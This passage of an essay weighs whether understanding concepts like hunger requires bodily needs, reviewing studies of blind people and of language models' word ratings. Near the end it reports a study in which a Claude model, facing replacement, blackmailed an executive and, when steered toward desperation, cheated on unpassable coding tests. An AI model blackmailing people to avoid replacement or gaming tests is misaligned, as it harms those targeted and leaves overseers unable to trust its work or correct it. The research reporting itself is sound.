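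The group's 2019 study of animals, which Inverse describes, compared 20 blind and 20 sighted adults. The participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out. The two groups did equally well in most cases. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

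*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found almost the reverse of what Locke expected. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. The blind participants had apparently learned how colour works from conversation more reliably than they had learned which things are which colour.

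Later studies also found differences in the details. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people shared a great deal of knowledge with sighted people but listed fewer perceptible features of animals. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, researchers measured brain activity while blind and sighted people made fine distinctions between words such as "flash" and "sparkle." They found no especially large differences between the groups anywhere in the cortex, although sighted people seemed to rely partly on appearance when they compared birds.

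These findings also concern semantic content. Blind and sighted people have the same basic needs, so a difference in needs can't explain why only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. The blind participants lacked information that sighted people get by looking and that speakers seldom put into words.

A person can understand a need without having it. Cats have to get taurine from their food, while healthy adult humans can make their own, but a vet knows what taurine deficiency is. The vet does have other needs, as do people who can't see or feel pain. A defender of the survival claim can therefore say that having some needs is what makes understanding possible, and that people can then learn about needs and sensations they don't have. No study of people can test this, because every participant is alive and has needs.

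### Telling a missing need from missing data

Language models don't have this limitation as test subjects, but they lack both bodily sensations and bodily needs. If a model understands hunger less well than people do, either lack could be the cause.

If models are only missing data, they should do worst on whatever people seldom describe, and they should improve when developers supply more information. If they are missing a need, they should do worst on matters close to survival, such as hunger and breathlessness, and extra information shouldn't help much. The best evidence for the survival view would be a model that came to understand hunger better after being given a need of its own, and improved more than a similar model given only more information about hunger. The experiments with robots that learned words for their needs did not include this comparison.

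Most of the evidence comes from word ratings. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro against two existing collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words on features not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how good or bad something is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how strongly they experience things through six senses and through actions with five parts of the body. The two collections had 4,442 words in common.

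Xu and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions as the people. When they asked the model how strongly it experienced something, it kept answering that it had no biological body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience it instead. The ratings therefore show what a model knows about human experience, which is a matter of semantic content, but not whether anything matters to the model.

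Xu and colleagues measured agreement by correlating a model's ranking of the words with people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4 scored 0.93 on how good or bad things are, 0.76 on touch, and 0.66 on actions with the hand and arm. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered only the two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5's median correlation was 0.64 on features that don't name a sense or movement and 0.35 on those that do. GPT-4's medians on the same two groups were 0.77 and 0.57.

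The 2025 study also compared each model with individual people, who don't agree perfectly with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor features, it found no sign that the model agreed with a person less than another person did. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movements.

This pattern fits the missing-data view better than the survival view. If a system needed a good of its own to learn what people find good or bad, the models should have done especially badly on that feature, but it was one of their strongest. They did badly on movements of the feet and torso, which have no special connection with staying alive. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often than other features, or that understanding movements depends more on having a body. If the second explanation is right, a body that moves would be enough,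 whether or not it was alive.

### Whether pictures help

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned only from text. Xu and colleagues found that the newer models had improved most on features related to sight. GPT-4's visual ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5, and it also improved greatly on how easy things are to imagine. Across the 18 features, how closely a feature was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

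GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the images contributed. Xu and colleagues also report that a more recent model, DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so a model can evidently reach that level without images.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of cause in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* by measuring how further training changed one model. They trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and movement ratings, then tested it on 1,572 English words. For every pair of words, they compared how similar the two were in the model's ratings and in people's. The correlation between these similarities rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

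Training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.577, and agreement about movements improved too, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, so the model had not merely memorised the answers. But training on sensory questions in a question-and-answer format hardly helped with the rating task. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from difficulty turning knowledge into ratings rather than from a lack of knowledge.

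Wu and colleagues gave the model numbers from people who have senses and needs, but did not give it senses or needs of its own. The improvement is therefore evidence that the model had been missing information, and that a system can get at least some of it second-hand.

### Hunger and other inner sensations

One of the six senses in the human ratings was *interoception*, the perception of what happens inside the body, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. The examples that raters saw at the start of each list included "hungry". The interoception ratings are the closest the study comes to testing the survival view.

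The table shows how far each model's agreement with a person fell short of the agreement between two people, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Zero means the model agreed with a person as well as another person did, and a negative number means it agreed better.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
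| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| How good or bad | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |

Every model did worse on at least one other sense than on inner sensations. GPT-4 did better on inner sensations than GPT-3.5 and matched a person almost as closely as another person would, though neither model needs food. Training on pictures is unlikely to explain the improvement, because pictures show little of what hunger feels like, and Gemini, which was also trained on pictures, did slightly worse on inner sensations than the text-only PaLM 2.

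Taste was the weakest sense for three of the four models. Wu and colleagues found that taste and smell are difficult because most words have little to do with either, so human ratings cluster near zero and give a model little to learn from. Even after training on English ratings, their model's correlation for taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, while it passed 0.8 for 7 of the 11 senses and body parts. A defender of the survival claim could argue that taste is difficult because it helps animals choose food, but Wu and colleagues' explanation is simpler.

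These ratings are still a crude test of a model's knowledge of hunger. Few of the 4,442 words concern bodily needs, and a model could rate "hungry" correctly but be poor at predicting how hunger changes over a day or affects someone's temper. A better test would have models make detailed predictions about needs, then compare their errors with those they make on equally obscure facts about, for example, how different engines sound. If models consistently did worse on needs, however much information they received, the survival view would gain some support.

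### What comes to mind without asking

Newer models also show a good deal of knowledge about feelings when asked, but they mention feelings less than people do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by giving them abstract words such as "justice" and asking for the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. A person might respond to "art" with a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

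In two experiments, the researchers sorted the responses into categories and compared how often each category came up for each word. One used 293 words and sorted responses into the senses and movement, inner states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. The other used 236 words and different categories. A third experiment asked for ratings instead, as Xu and colleagues' did, and covered 751 nouns and 14 features. The table gives the best model's average correlation with people and the correlation expected between two groups of people.

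| Task | Best model | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| List what comes to mind, 293 words | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List what comes to mind, 236 words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate words on named features | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models produced too many word associations and too few inner states and emotions. They resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, but they did better on the rating task.

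The gap in the first two rows is probably the finding in this research that most favours the survival view. Needs affect what people think about. A hungry person notices bakeries without anyone mentioning food. If nothing matters to a model, it makes sense that it would bring up feelings less often unless asked about them. The gap would then be evidence about significance, while the ratings are evidence about semantic content.

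But there are more ordinary explanations. Developers train chatbots to give informative answers, and a definition-like answer to "justice" may seem more informative than a memory of being treated unfairly. The first experiment also compared models' English responses with German speakers' data, which may have lowered the correlation, although the second experiment had a similar result. Researchers could ask the models to answer as particular people with specific histories, since a persona greatly improved GPT-4.5's imitation of people in the Turing test. If that made the models' answers like people's, their usual style of answering would be a better explanation than a missing need. If neither personas nor training on human lists had that effect but an artificial need did, the survival view would have much better evidence than it has now.

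### Emotion concepts that change what a model does

Knowing about an emotion is different from acting under its influence, but the two are connected in at least one model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method worked as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one.
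2. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This left a vector for each emotion.
4. They measured how strongly each vector was present when the model processed other text, and added or subtracted vectors to see how the model's behaviour changed.

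The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was stronger for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000. The words were otherwise identical, so the model's activity reflected what the dose meant for the person. This is good evidence about semantic content, because it shows the model connects the concept of terror with danger to someone.

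The vectors also affect what the model does. In one test, the model played an office assistant and read emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the rate rose to 72%, and when they strengthened the "calm" vector, it fell to zero. In another test, the model was given coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly boosted. With the vector boosted, the model sometimes cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

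These results also give some evidence about speaker meaning. The emotional pattern just before the model began a reply predicted the tone of the reply (a correlation of 0.87) better than the pattern at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the model had prepared something about its answer before producing the first word. That resembles the first kind of intention Piantadosi and Hill described, in which words come from an internal representation of what they express. The result doesn't show that the model intended the user to recognise an intention.

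The vectors look somewhat like hunger in that both affect behaviour. But hunger depends on the animal's own condition, while these vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing at the moment. The model uses the same vectors for a user, itself and a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the model's activity and found no good evidence of one, though they note that the model could recover such a state by looking back at earlier text. A hungry dog, by contrast, stays hungry while it chases a ball. Sofroniew and colleagues expect the model to have a concept of hunger too, but say chatbots rarely express such states outside role play.

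One of their examples does involve a limit on the model's own work. During a long programming session, the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks to finish, and the "desperate" vector became stronger. Running short of tokens is a little like running short of food, since the session can't continue without them. But the model was processing a sentence about the shortage, so the vector may have responded as it would to a similar sentence in a story about someone else.

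An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving the model false information about its budget. If the vector followed the false number, it would be tracking a description, like the energy scores in the survival worlds. If some internal state followed the real limit, persisted when the conversation changed topic, and led the model to save tokens, it would work much more like hunger. Even then, a critic could ask whether running out would be bad for the model or only for the user waiting for the program.
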